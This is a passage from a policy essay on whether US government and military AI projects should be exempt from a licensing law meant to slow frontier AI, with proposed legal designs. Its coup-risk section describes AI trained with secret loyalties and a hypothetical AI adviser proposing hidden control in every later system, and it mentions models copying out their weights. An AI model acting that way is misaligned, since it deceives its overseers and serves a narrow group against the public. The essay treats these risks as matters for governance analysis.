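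Foreign developers also limit how long a slowdown would last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to do so. The accompanying paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If that is right, an exempt American project would end the slowdown before China did only if it started with at least 45% of the frontier's computation. Under a purely American rule, exempting a national laboratory working alone would therefore matter little, while exempting contractors would matter a lot. If China stopped too, even the laboratory's small project could determine when the slowdown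 ended.

### What the numbers leave out

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the project in the table's last row also improved its methods at that rate, its effective computation would grow sixfold a year instead of twofold. It would then take 2.8 years instead of 5.6 to match what the companies would have achieved after one year with both better methods and more chips.

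However, the companies' own staff make many of these improvements. If the law stopped their research as well as their training runs, the exempt project would have to make more of the improvements itself. Progress in methods is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. One discovery of that size by a government team would make any prediction based on chips wrong.

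A complete stop might or might not strengthen the government project's staff. It would leave many specialists with less to do, and some would join the only project still training large models. Others would refuse military work or fail to get a security clearance. Secrecy would slow down those who did join, because researchers who are not allowed to discuss their results with colleagues repeat one another's mistakes.

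The table also leaves out funding. Companies buy chips with sales revenue and with money from investors who expect future sales. If the pooled project in the first row lost that funding and grew only threefold a year, it would stay ahead for about 16 months of where the companies would have been, then fall behind. Congress could make up the difference, but it would have to pay more each year.

The largest uncertainty is whether AI systems will do most AI research themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance of very fast progress after full automation. In that case, better software alone would bring about three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months. A project that was 1.4 years behind might still reach automation 1.4 years late, but we could then infer little from its original share of the chips about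 how fast it would progress afterward.

### Refusing any exception

In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions "including for governments or militaries". He also wanted a cap on the computation anyone may use in training, lowered over the years as methods improved.

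His main argument is that the danger does not depend on who owns the model. He believes superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its builders, so an army's model is as deadly as a company's. He also guesses that making such systems safe could take thirty years or more, far longer than any delay in the table. For someone who shares his view, a halt with an exemption is only a delay, and it ends before the safety problem is solved.

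Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and kept well short of talking or planning. He would drop it if it complicated the ban even slightly. The exception depends on the kind of system rather than who owns it, which is consistent with his reasoning, and an AI law could make the same distinction. It would let a military medical laboratory train a model of proteins but not a general-purpose model.

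Many objections to the article were about enforcement. It said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, one reader who put the chance of catastrophe below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane". Another pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war, though neither country had nuclear weapons. This argument is about how to stop other countries, so someone could reject the airstrikes and still want an American law to bind the Pentagon.

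The likelihood of catastrophe is more relevant. A person who thinks the chance is a few percent, and that good safeguards could reduce it further, may reasonably let a well-run defence laboratory keep operating. The no-exception view also needs to show that the danger justifies its remedy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the danger at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's case into separate claims and finds much less argument for two of them: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments need to enact it now.

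MIRI's draft treaty applies the no-exception rule to states directly. Each country would promise not to conduct training runs above 10^24 operations or permit them in its territory. Because the promise binds the government itself, it avoids the American problem with "person". The limit for further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect is 10^23 operations. The test case starts from a company's existing weights and uses 3 × 10^26 operations, which would be 3,000 times that limit.

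The treaty would let an international technical body approve larger training runs for activities it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but either the United States or China could veto the approval. A military project could be approved only if the other country did not object. The two countries might agree not to veto each other's projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept underground nuclear testing out of their 1963 test ban, and the treaty would then lose most of its effect on frontier AI.

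The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is weakest on feasibility. They admit that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they list secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the things that could defeat it. If governments would sign only a treaty that exempted their own laboratories, a supporter of a slowdown would have to choose between that treaty and none. The worked example suggests that an exemption limited to a small, slow-growing project might be worth accepting, at least for someone who thinks that a few years would help.

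### Putting one state project in front

In the government-led project that Leopold Aschenbrenner envisions, all American frontier work would be exempt from licensing, and a lead over China would leave time for safety work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine this reasoning in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They accept that speeding up American work could reduce racing with China, because a longer lead would give the Americans more time to pause later.

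In the worked example, pooling would put the American project about five months ahead of where the leading company would have been. Adding the six-month lead in Scher and colleagues' estimate gives a lead over China of about 11 months. If the project paused for all 11 months, it would move on when China caught up, about six months later than the companies would have without a rule. That slowdown is no longer than the one from simply stopping the companies, since both would end when China caught up. But the project would give researchers 11 months to study a dangerous model before anyone else had one.

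But Davidson and Hadshar suggest that if the government centralised development to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time could become politically harder, even with a longer lead. China might also pool its own companies' resources and keep the gap the same. Davidson and Hadshar expect bureaucracy to slow a central project and think that fewer projects could mean less innovation. Those effects would disappoint Aschenbrenner, but people who want a slowdown would welcome them.

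Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would be a net harm, mainly because it would concentrate power, but Forethought stresses its uncertainty and warns against being sure that centralising would be good. It compares one project with several, none of them stopped. When a licensing law has already halted the companies, the alternative to one exempt project is no project. The benefits Forethought attributes to competition, such as companies examining one another's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible, would shrink whether or not the exempt project went ahead.

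### Fewer developers at the same speed

Some people would support licensing even if an exempt project reached every level on the original date, because fewer projects would be building dangerous models and each of those projects has some chance of losing control of its model. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance and that the chances are independent. The probability that at least one loses control is then about 23% with five projects (1 − 0.95^5) and 5% with one.

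This is probably the best argument for a licensing law that exempts the military, because it doesn't depend on any delay. It holds even if the military project is fairly careless. An exempt project could be four times as likely to lose control as each company, and the total risk would still be slightly lower, at 20%.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that projects fail independently. Developers use similar methods, hire from the same pool and read the same research. If a flaw in the shared method would make every project fail, five projects are no more dangerous than one, and cutting the number doesn't reduce the risk. The gain also disappears if the exemption admits several contractors, each with its own defence project. And the single project might be much more than four times as risky if it worked in a hurry, in secret and without an outside inspector, as the American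 plutonium plants did for decades.

The number of projects also affects the risk of theft. One project has fewer security systems to defend than five, and the government would probably help to protect it. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that it would also attract more determined attacks, and that a very large project might have as many people and buildings to guard as several smaller ones. They think one project's weights would be harder to steal, but can't say whether this would outweigh the stronger attacks. A stolen copy could quickly undo the reduction in the number of developers.

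### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that racing is still a mistake. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The second is that states are rational and know this. The case for racing depends on both, since otherwise there would be either no decisive advantage to win or no rival racing for it.

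If both are true, they argue, a state would have to get past three dangers to benefit from winning. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack before the state finished the project, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. If the state did finish, it might lose control of the system, which by assumption could defeat the world's strongest armies and so could also defeat its makers. Finally, the few people who controlled the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

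If the assumption about military advantage is correct, loss of control is also more likely. Gradual improvement would let rivals keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability. Engineers would then have little time to adapt control methods that worked on weaker systems, and racing would draw money and staff away from that work.

Theft creates a further dilemma. If a rival can steal the project's results, the project speeds up the rival too, and if it can't, the rival has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could avoid both outcomes by hiding the project, because a frontier data centre is too large and uses too much electricity. This objection to secrecy is weaker for a laboratory that starts from a company's weights and uses a modest machine, but such a laboratory would also be less likely to frighten a rival into war.

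One objection is that rational rivals have tolerated this sort of danger before. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project through its spies and did not attack it, although the two countries were allies at the time. The United States had the bomb alone for four years and did not strike the Soviet programme. Katzke and Futerman can answer that early nuclear weapons did not give their owner the complete dominance that racers expect from superintelligence. That answer is fair, but it limits their strongest conclusion to AI that would give such dominance. If AI brings large but gradual military gains, as they think possible for less advanced systems, both the danger of war and the need to race fall.

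They don't discuss a country that stops its companies and exempts its army, but their argument is directly relevant. Such a country would give up the commercial benefits of frontier AI and keep the military work, which a rival would fear most.

### How a rival state would read the exemption

A rival government cares mostly about what an American model could do to it, so it would still worry if American companies stopped and the Pentagon's suppliers continued. Yudkowsky made this point in 2023 when he wrote that if the policy started in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

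The problem is worse with AI than with most technologies because military and civilian systems are so alike, especially when they share the same weights. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe the gap between them as unusually small in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They are discussing AI that helps to choose targets, where rivals may respond to one another's investments and policymakers may resist regulating alone for fear of losing an advantage.

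Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rival might reason. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead, since that is the smaller risk. It would hold back if it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

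Chinese officials would make the same calculation about the United States. An American law that stopped the companies would lower their estimate of the chance that the Americans build superintelligence, but only to the chance that the exempt project succeeds alone. If they put that chance at 15% and their own risk of losing control at 10%, the pause would not change their decision.

However, Katzke and Futerman believe that states can hold back with much less than certainty that their rivals will too. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, both countries get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those numbers, a country does better on average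 by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. A civilian pause with a military exemption might give a rival that much confidence.

But the result depends on how bad racing is. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back, and a visible exemption could easily prevent an agreement. If a country thought it could win alone, control the system and come out better than under mutual restraint, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model, and argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

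A rival might take the pause more seriously if it could see that the exempt project was small. Satellites can show whether a weapons laboratory has built a huge data centre, but not whether a contractor's data centre is doing military work. Scher and colleagues expect that under a voluntary system, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Both governments also have reasons to want an exemption. China's rules on generative AI already leave out models that are not offered to the public, and China's leaders would probably not be surprised if Congress exempted American government laboratories. Exempting both sides' projects could make an agreement easier to sign, as the exception for underground nuclear tests did in 1963, but each side would then have to keep up with the other's exempt project, so the two armed forces would race while companies slowed down.

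In the worst case, the rival responds with force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, as one way China might try to slow a centralised American project.

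None of this evidence comes from an actual AI pause, because no country has tried one. The payoffs are invented, and a war game reflects its designers' assumptions. A rival would probably trust a pause less if it exempted the military, but whether that would matter depends on how large the exempt project was and how frightened the rival already was.

### Who would control an exempt project

A slowdown with an exemption also changes who has the best AI. In the worked example, an exempt project that starts with a tenth of the frontier's computation overtakes the frozen civilian models after 1.4 years. After three years it can use 12.5 times as much computation as the largest training run any company made before the law, and the gap keeps widening. A licence strict enough to stop companies from training larger models would therefore gradually give the exempt project a monopoly on the most capable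 models.

Davidson and colleagues explain why that is dangerous. They ask how a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, using AI much more capable than today's, which could surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could replace those people with systems that obey a single person. It could also have secret loyalties, if its makers trained it to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. A few leaders could also keep the strongest systems to themselves.

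An exempt project would make the second and third of these dangers worse. Finding a secret loyalty takes auditors who understand AI about as well as the project's own staff do. If companies had been frozen at an older level of AI for several years, perhaps nobody outside the project could check its models. Secrecy would then protect the project's leaders from their own government as well as from foreign spies. A single project also doesn't compete for customers, so it has little reason to share its best models.

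In one scenario, the US government sets up a single project in 2030 under a director with very broad authority. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As superintelligence approaches, he comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests building his own hidden control into every later system. He does not set out to seize power. A conscientious official might accept his reason for each step, and no outside licensing officer is there to question him.

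Private companies are not a safe alternative. Davidson and colleagues name the heads of AI projects among the people most likely to stage such a coup, along with heads of state and military officials. Scher and colleagues think that on the present course a private company will probably build superintelligence first, and that one to ten people could end up controlling it. Defenders of an exemption could reasonably say they would rather trust a president than a chief executive, since a government project at least works for elected officials and spends money that Congress must approve.

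Presidents leave office and voters can replace them, but that protection is weaker if the project could help a president stay in power. Congress can cut off funding, but it has to know enough about the project to see a reason to. The danger could also extend beyond the country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government if AI then improved itself fast enough. The group's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether several governments should develop AGI together instead.

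Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless it is needed to reduce other risks, such as racing and theft. If a government does centralise, they prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation, with oversight from the legislature and the courts. They also suggest that the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that contracts let both the government and the company veto especially dangerous projects. Anthropic's refusal to change its terms for the Pentagon was a veto of this kind, though a competitor soon took the work. If a government laboratory had trained the model itself, no company would have been involved that could refuse.

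These safeguards work against a slowdown. Several exempt suppliers could check one another and would make it harder for one group to hold the only advanced model, but they would also bring more chips into exempt work and might compete to be first. A single laboratory with a fixed computing budget would delay frontier progress longest, but after a few years it would have the most capable models in the country, and nobody outside it could properly examine them.

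## Ways to bring government projects under a rule

Defence and intelligence agencies already follow some AI rules written by presidents and defence secretaries. None limits how capable a model an agency may train. In 2026 members of Congress tried to write parts of these rules into statute. None of their bills had become law by early December, but several contain mechanisms that a licensing law could borrow.

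### The rules agencies follow now

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senior officials must approve many weapons that choose their own targets, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

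The review before development happens early enough to stop a project, but it covers only weapons. The Pentagon could train a general-purpose model without this approval, because such a model is not a weapon while it is in training. The directive also applies only to the Pentagon, and the laboratory in the test case belongs to the Energy Department.

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 covered more agencies and more kinds of AI. A framework published with it banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep people in charge of it, unless the agency's chief AI officer waived these steps in writing. These rules covered only the use of AI. Rather than restrict training, the memorandum told the Energy Department to start a pilot project on frontier-scale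 training.

Trump rescinded that memorandum and its guidance in June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. NSPM-11 still requires testing, legal compliance and systems that operators can monitor and correct, as the earlier memorandum did, but it leaves agencies to work out most of the details, some of them in a classified annex. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

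NSPM-11 does not limit training either. It allows agencies to develop AI themselves where a commercial product is not secure enough or does not suit the mission. It also calls on officials to plan new high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". If Congress pays for them, a government laboratory could train larger models than it can now.

The memorandum also weakens one of the few outside checks. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system the military depends on. A contractor would therefore probably be unable to keep a veto like the one Davidson and colleagues recommend for especially dangerous projects. Nobody can enforce the memorandum in court, and a later president can rescind it, as Trump rescinded Biden's.

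### What Congress tried in 2026

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in June 2026. Before the Pentagon used AI for high-consequence work such as lethal targeting or cyber attacks, a very senior official would have to certify in writing that the department had tested the system, reviewed its legality and documented its known failures. The armed services committees would get 15 days' notice or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours afterwards. These duties would begin at "operational deployment", which excludes testing and experiments in a controlled environment, so a laboratory could finish training a model before any of them applied.

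Gillibrand's reporting rules would apply earlier. A frontier developer under a Pentagon contract would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights or a model's attempt to copy them out, and seven days to report worrying behaviour, including automated research "toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the committees, and would also have to report incidents it discovered itself. Congress could therefore learn during a training run that a military project was getting out of control, though the bill gives nobody a new power to stop it. Even these rules probably wouldn't cover the test case, because the Secretary of Defense does not write the Energy Department's contracts.

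Two other Democrats' bills concentrate on weapons and surveillance. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would restrict lethal autonomous force and domestic monitoring. The Secretary of Defense would have to sign any waiver personally and notify Congress within five days, and could renew it after a year (Congress.wiki, 2026). Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would legally require reviews before development and before fielding, the directive's strongest feature, but again only for weapons.

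Gillibrand also joined a Republican, Jim Banks, to introduce S. 5601 in September. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years, or that use a model from a company that has. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that these companies would have to describe their defences against theft and sabotage, recertify this information every 90 days, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee. Of the four bills, it has the best claim to bipartisan support, but it would limit what developers may build the least.

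Any of these ideas would most likely become law through the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. The Senate committee's version for fiscal 2027 draws mainly on a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would require operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous systems, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's version would also ban using AI to track or profile people in the United States. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

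The House version of the FY 2027 defense policy bill contains a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise during development, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The version the House committee approved also had a framework for putting new models on Pentagon systems faster. Neither chamber's published AI provisions would cap training or require permission for it.

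The House narrowly passed its bill on 22 July. A week earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its own bill, short of the 60 votes needed, mainly because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the size of the budget. Committee staff began negotiating a compromise anyway. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step on a shell bill that might carry the compromise along with government funding (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiators had not yet released the text, so outsiders could not tell which AI clauses had survived. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic chairs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee.

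### A licence for everyone, with a cleared branch

The most direct design is to require the government to get a licence and have officials with security clearances handle the secret applications. Congress would define "person" to include every department and agency, and state that contractors at federal sites need a licence too. In the test case, the Energy Department and its contractor would apply together, giving the planned number of operations, the source of the starting weights and the safeguards. The cleared officials would run their tests inside the laboratory and keep the file classified. They would work outside the Energy Department, perhaps in a branch of the Commerce Department, so that one department would not again be both owner and examiner.

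Training could not start until the branch approved it, so a 90-day review would roughly double the time an 87-day run takes from application to finished model.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court secretly reviews government requests to wiretap suspected spies and terrorists, normally with nobody arguing the other side. From 1979 to 2012 it refused about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications. In 2013 its presiding judge responded to critics that about a quarter of the applications over three months had changed substantially during review. A cleared AI branch might likewise improve the safeguards on many runs and stop very few. That would satisfy supporters of testing, but supporters of a slowdown would need the statute to set a ceiling that the branch could not waive.

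This design fails when the president wants a training run to go ahead, because he could overrule a branch inside the Commerce Department or dismiss its head. An independent commission would be harder to overrule but more open to the objection that it intrudes on the president's powers as commander in chief.

The branch could also miss a run that nobody declared. Congress could reduce this danger by forbidding agencies to spend money on unlicensed training runs above the threshold. It already uses spending bans for the opposite purpose, to keep civilian nuclear licensing away from weapons work. An official who knowingly spends money that Congress has withheld commits a crime under the Antideficiency Act, and the agency must report the breach to Congress. Prosecutors have apparently never brought a case, but finance staff take the law seriously, and they see payments that a licensing office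 would not.

### An internal regulator and an outside board

Agencies would accept a regulator of their own more easily than an outside one. The Energy Department would set up an office separate from the weapons programme, write standards for large training runs and require the office's approval for each run. A board of outsiders with security clearances would read the office's files, make recommendations and report to Congress.

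An internal office can hold up a project if a statute requires its consent or report before the project can proceed. Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983, and major weapons cannot normally go into full production until the office has reported on them. The Senate committee wants the office to test autonomous weapons too. But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and an office with too few testers has to delay projects or examine less.

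In the test case, the laboratory would apply to the new office, which answers to the same secretary who wants the model. The office might insist on better protection for the weights, and its staff would know the laboratory well enough to ask good questions. If they refused approval, the secretary could replace them.

The outside board would be too slow to make up for this. On the timetable Congress gave the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the Energy Secretary has 45 days to answer a recommendation and then 90 more to prepare a plan, but the run would be over in 87 days. A board for AI would need a different power, such as the right to pause a run for 30 days unless the secretary personally overrode the pause and told Congress why. Even then, it could lack enough members to act, as the nuclear board did in 2025.

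### Waivers that expire

Under this design, government projects need a licence, but the president can exempt a particular one for a limited time. The federal hazardous-waste law of 1976 works this way. It applies to federal sites, but the president may exempt one if he finds that doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts up to a year, and he needs a new finding to renew it. Every January he must tell Congress which exemptions he granted and why. The amended Clean Air Act has a similar clause.

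A lawsuit over a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, known as Area 51, tested the hazardous-waste version. In 1994 former workers and the widows of two others sued the Air Force and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They said that contractors had made people ill by burning dangerous waste in open trenches, and that the EPA had failed to inspect the site. The EPA inspected it during the case, and the trial judge ruled that the law required the agency to publish its findings unless the president exempted the site. President Bill Clinton exempted it in September 1995, but only from requirements that would reveal classified information to unauthorized people, so the site still had to handle its waste lawfully.

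The workers still lost. The Air Force argued that the evidence they needed was a state secret, and in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) a federal appeals court agreed and upheld the dismissal of the case. The court also rejected the workers' argument that Congress meant the presidential exemption to be the only way to withhold such facts. Clinton and successors from both parties kept renewing the exemption year after year.

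The yearly deadline did little at Groom Lake, because each president had the same reason for secrecy as the last. The exemption's narrow wording had more effect. Cleared inspectors from another agency entered one of the most secret places in the country, and although the exemption kept their findings from the public, the Air Force still had to follow the rules on waste. A waiver for an AI project could likewise keep the application secret from the public while still requiring the safety tests.

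The yearly schedule in waste law is less suitable for AI. A one-year waiver would last four times as long as the run in the test case. If the laboratory started in early January, it would finish by the end of March, but Congress would not learn of the run until the following January's report, nine months after it ended. An AI law should attach the waiver to one run with a stated maximum number of operations, and require notice to Congress before the run begins. To enforce the reporting, Congress could restrict officials' travel. The Senate's defence bill already restricts travel for officials who have not met set objectives, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

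It matters even more whether a waiver stands or lapses if Congress does nothing. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to overturn a waiver only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. If a waiver stands unless Congress objects, a president who wants to exempt a project needs the support of just over a third of one chamber.

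Gillibrand's bill reverses that default for autonomous weapons outside its listed exceptions. The Pentagon could field one only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. The request would include a classified annex, Senate debate would be limited to ten hours, and the approval would expire after three years. If an AI licensing law applied this rule before training, the laboratory could not start its run until both houses had voted for it. The main weakness is that members might approve almost anything the Pentagon called urgent, much as they pass its budget every year.

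### Limits on computing that ignore purpose

A limit on computation could apply to every large cluster, whoever owns it and whatever the model is for. Chip makers would report large sales, data centres would register their machines, and operators would refuse any training run above the limit. Much of the duty would fall on private companies, which courts would readily treat as "persons". Officials could enforce the limit without knowing a model's purpose, and owners could not avoid it by relabelling the model.

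The run in the test case would use three times as many operations as a cap of 10^26 allows, so the operator would have to refuse it. The laboratory could cut the run to a third, which would take 29 days instead of 87. If the law instead capped the number of chips in a cluster, at 10,000 rather than the 40,000 in the test case, the full run would take nearly a year but produce an equally capable model.

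More efficient training methods would weaken any fixed cap on compute. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^26 operations in three years would match a run of 2.7 × 10^27 operations today. To keep capability from rising, the cap would have to fall by a factor of three each year, and whoever had the power to set it would have to approve each cut. Operators would also have to count related runs together, since a laboratory could otherwise stay under the cap by splitting its training into several runs and carrying the weights from one to the next.

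The design fails most seriously for machines the government already has. El Capitan, for example, which a national laboratory operates, could do the run without any new chips. Congress has more control over new machines, because it can refuse to fund government clusters above a certain size. That control weakens when private investors pay, as Argonne hopes they will for its planned centre.

Outsiders can check compliance with this design better than with the others because large clusters are hard to hide, so it might have some value to a rival government. But it conflicts directly with NSPM-11, which calls for more government computing, and with the interests of chip makers and cloud companies.

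### An exemption that ends with civilian use

Congress could exempt military projects from licensing but end the exemption for any model put to civilian use. An agency would declare a project exempt, keep records of the training and promise to use the model only for defence or intelligence. If the agency lent the model to a civilian department, or the contractor sold access to it, the developer would have to stop that use and apply for a licence. The EU AI Act follows a similar principle by excluding AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

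This design targets companies that use defence work to avoid a licence, but a penalty imposed after training would not restore the delay they avoided. Congress could make companies wait to sell any model trained under the exemption, say for a year longer than an ordinary review would have taken. A company earning billions of dollars a month would then gain nothing by calling its next commercial model a defence project.

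Ending the exemption when a model is sold would not affect the laboratory in the test case, because nobody intends to sell its model. The laboratory could train the model and use it in secret for years without losing the exemption. A stricter rule would also deny the exemption to any model built on commercial weights. The laboratory would then need a licence before it began training, unless it trained a model from scratch, which it probably could not do.

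The boundary would be hard to police. A contractor could use a secret model's answers to train a smaller commercial one (distillation), or take home the methods its engineers had learned. National laboratories also mix military and civilian work, so a weapons laboratory that used its model on a fusion experiment might lose the exemption by accident. Its lawyers would then press for exceptions until few uses counted as civilian. Requiring a licence after a model's weights had spread would not bring them back. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) notes, in discussing the export controls on Anthropic's models, that action after release does not always work, especially for open-source models.

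### Comparing the five

The table's last column is a judgement based on the 2026 bills and on who would resist each design.

| Design | Protects secrets | Independent of the project | Could stop the run in the test case | Likelihood of enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for all, with a cleared branch | Fairly well; more people read the file | Yes, unless the president intervenes | Yes, before it starts | Low |
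| Internal regulator with an outside board | Very well | The board is; the regulator is not | Only if the secretary lets the regulator refuse | Moderate |
| Expiring waivers reported to Congress | Well, with classified reports | Partly; depends on Congress | Only if Congress must approve first | Moderate for reports, low for prior approval |
| Limits on chips or compute | Well for the model, poorly for the site | Yes for rented machines, little for the government's own | Yes on rented machines; doubtful on its own | Very low |
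| Exemption lost after civilian use | Very well | No, until a civilian use begins | No, unless commercial weights also end the exemption | Moderate |

Congress is least likely to pass the designs that could stop a training run. The combination most likely to pass is an internal regulator whose approval is required by law, plus notice to the armed services committees before any training run above the threshold. Each part could be modeled on the 2026 bills or existing weapons law, and the Pentagon would keep control of its secrets. This combination would give an exempt project some safeguards and Congress a chance to object, but it would delay the project only for as long as the regulator's review took.

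People who want a slowdown could add a cap on the computing operations an agency may use without a vote of both houses. Most of the slowdown would come from this cap, because it would not rely on anyone in the department to refuse. It would also face nearly all the opposition, and Trump would almost certainly object to it as a limit on military AI.

The annual defence bill is the most promising place for such a rule, because a president can more easily veto a separate AI law than the bill that authorises military pay and weapons. Trump vetoed the defence bill for fiscal 2021, but Congress overrode him (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). The new majorities will begin writing the fiscal 2028 bill after the president's budget request, due in early February 2027.
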